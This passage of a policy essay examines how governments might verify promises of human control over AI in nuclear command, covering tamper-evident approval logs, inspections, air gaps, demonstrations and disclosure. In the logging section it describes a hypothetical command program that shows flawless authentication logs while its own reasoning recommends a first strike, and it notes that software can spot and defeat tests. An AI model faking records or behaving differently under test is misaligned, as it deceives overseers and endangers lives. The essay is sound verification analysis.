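Secrecy makes these promises harder to check. To prove that no automatic path runs from the sensors to the missiles, a government would have to show its rival the whole path. The rival would then know which cables to cut and which programs to search for flaws. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments agree on which code, weights, training data and logs inspectors may see, under rules that protect secrets. But even full access would not settle the question, because there is no method that experts accept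 as proof of how a large model will behave.

They also propose research into whether limits on computing power could restrict dangerous military AI. Large models need a lot of computing power, which inspectors can measure more easily than intentions. Such limits would do little to verify human control, however, because an automatic launch rule can be a few lines of code.

Governments have made promises of this kind before. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check the other's target settings, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes.

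### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. One possible safeguard is a tamper-evident record of each human approval. Software combines the *n*th record, *m*ₙ, with a random number, *r*ₙ, and computes a short fingerprint called a hash. It then combines that fingerprint with the previous entry in a chain:

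*c*ₙ = H(*m*ₙ, *r*ₙ) and *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *c*ₙ)

Changing an old record changes its fingerprint and every later entry in the chain. A government could send the fingerprints to its rival every day without revealing the records. The random number prevents the rival from guessing a likely record and checking whether its fingerprint matches. The government could later release selected records from exercises, with their random numbers, and the rival could confirm that nobody had altered them.

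This would prove that a record is old, but not that it is true. A program with access to an officer's electronic key could approve a message in the officer's name. Fujimoto and Benz give a hypothetical example of nuclear command software that displays flawless authentication logs while its actual reasoning leads it to recommend a first strike. A much simpler program could also write "approved by the duty officer" in a log.

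Approval times could help show whether officers read the messages. If they approved 500 exercise messages within a second each, they probably weren't reading them. But a government could cheat by adding realistic delays, and sharing the real times would reveal how quickly its crews respond. In practice, the records could only cover exercises, since no inspector would be checking them during a nuclear war.

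### Visiting the crews

Inspectors could visit a command post, read its checklists and interview the officers. They should ask what happens if the crew does nothing. A country that relies on people to launch its missiles also has to recruit, train and house them for years, which is hard to fake.

However, missiles that have a crew may not need one to launch. Inspectors who visited only the Soviet missile silos would have found people there but missed Perimeter, which could launch the missiles without them. A crew might also have orders to approve whatever the computer recommends, or have training that encourages this, as Patriot crews did in 2003.

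Visits would reveal where command posts are, when shifts change and how many people are needed to keep a post working, all of which would help an enemy plan an attack. Governments could reduce the risk by inviting inspectors to a training school instead, where they could watch officers practise refusing a bad order. The inspectors would get good evidence about doctrine but very little about the equipment in the real command posts.

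### Keeping AI away from the launch circuits

Physically separating AI from launch systems comes closest to traditional arms control, because inspectors can look for a connecting cable. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who heads the pro-disarmament Arms Control Association, proposes keeping AI programs for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. His speech also calls for automated "tripwires" that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. A tripwire could help the country that installs it, but if it is software, a rival will find it as hard to check as the rest of the system.

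Under the separation proposal, a computer could show a warning on a screen, but an officer would have to enter any order on separate equipment. Inspectors could trace the wiring, seal the cabinets and check the seals on their next visit. To cheat, a government could hide a radio link, build a second connection elsewhere or break the seals when a war began. If one of 200 command systems contained a hidden connection, inspectors who examined ten at random would have a 5% chance of choosing that system. Examining all 200 would reveal most of the command network to the inspectors.

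Separating the computer from the launch equipment is probably worthwhile even without inspections, because it protects a country from its own software errors and from intruders. Its main weakness is that the officer can copy the computer's recommendation into the launch equipment without questioning it, in which case having no cable between the two makes little difference.

### Demonstrations that software can recognise

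In a demonstration, a government would feed simulated attack data into its command system while the crew withheld approval, and foreign observers would check that the system issued no launch order. If observers watched 30 demonstrations without an automatic order, the rule of three would put the chance of an automatic order in similar conditions below about 10%. This assumes that nobody changes the system for the observers.

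Software can easily defeat a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars showed. In 2015 American regulators announced that the cars could detect an official emissions test and turned on their full pollution controls only during it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Regulators found out because independent researchers had tested the cars on ordinary roads, but nobody can run an equivalent test on a rival's nuclear command system.

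Even an honest demonstration would reveal how quickly the system responds and perhaps what data it treats as a sign of an attack. If observers supplied their own test data, they could learn more about whether the system works but could also look for signals that it ignores. Using substitute equipment would reduce this risk, but observers would have less reason to believe that the real equipment works the same way.

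### Disclosure without inspection

Governments could also explain what they do, as the UN resolution asks. Kimball wants nuclear states to report regularly to an expert international body on the AI tools in their command systems and the safeguards around them. A useful report would list the tasks that software may perform alone, the points where a person must act and the process for changing either. States could report all this without publishing code or the locations of command posts.

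Lying in a report is easier than cheating on any of the other proposals, since a government can simply omit a system. But if a government makes a specific false claim, such as that no AI model filters its warning data, a leaked contract, a former officer or a foreign intelligence service could expose it. A promise of "human control" is so vague that almost no leak could contradict it.

The American government is easier to check than most because Congress holds public hearings and auditors publish reports, although much of the detail is secret. Kimball notes that Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". He was referring to the analysis of large streams of data. His statement doesn't show which AI outputs reach a president, but it gives Congress a good reason to ask. Fail-safe reviews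 could check the answer without giving foreign inspectors access. The main drawback is that other governments may be less open, and Washington could do little to verify their reports.

### The case for promises that nobody can check

A promise of human control can affect a weapon years before anyone could use it. If policy requires a human to act before launch, engineers have to provide controls, communications and enough time for that person to respond. Allowing time for a human decision could make Golden Dome's satellites much heavier, for example. These design choices can be expensive to reverse. Officers also learn procedures based on the promise, and legislators can ask a programme manager why a new system doesn't follow it.

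Governments also have their own reasons to keep such a promise, since no leader wants software to start a nuclear war by mistake or take the decision away from them. Fujimoto and Benz argue that each country should want its adversaries to keep human control too, because an unpredictable automatic system would endanger both sides. A promise that matches a government's interests needs less checking than a limit on missiles, where secretly building more could bring an advantage.

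The 1994 agreement on targets offers some support for this view. The United States aimed its land-based missiles at the open ocean, so an American missile launched by accident would probably have landed there. This made an accident less dangerous even though Moscow could not verify the change. The change would not have limited an intentional attack, because crews could restore the old targets before launching.

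The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging example. It has no formal verification system, partly because the same laboratories can do civilian and military work, as Fujimoto and Benz point out. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet leaders saw a military advantage in breaking the promise. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may see a similar advantage in automatic retaliation.

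### How a kept promise could still create false confidence

Even if every government keeps its promise of human control, software can still shape the decision to use nuclear weapons, and this may be a greater danger than a broken promise. A president can make the final decision personally after software has filtered the warning, judged it reliable and ranked the options. The Biden–Xi statement does not restrict any of these steps. For this reason, Kimball considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient.

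Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious false warning reaches a president once every 50 years and the president would launch in response to one in 100 of them. A mistaken launch would then happen once every 5,000 years on average. If confident advice from an AI model raised the share to one in ten, the average would be once every 500 years. The president would still make the decision, so checking whether the promise of human control was kept wouldn't detect the tenfold increase in risk. Better software could also reduce the number of false warnings, and the check wouldn't detect that improvement either.

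A rival could also trust the promise too much. If Chinese leaders believed that an American president would personally check any warning, they might take more risks with a missile test during a crisis. They would be wrong to rely on that check if the president had ten minutes and depended on a model's summary.

This objection is much stronger against the Biden–Xi wording than against the 2022 wording, which covers the actions that inform a decision. The broader promise would be harder to keep, because officers would have to examine warnings and advice instead of just approving the result. Among the nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have endorsed it, but Russia, China and India have not.
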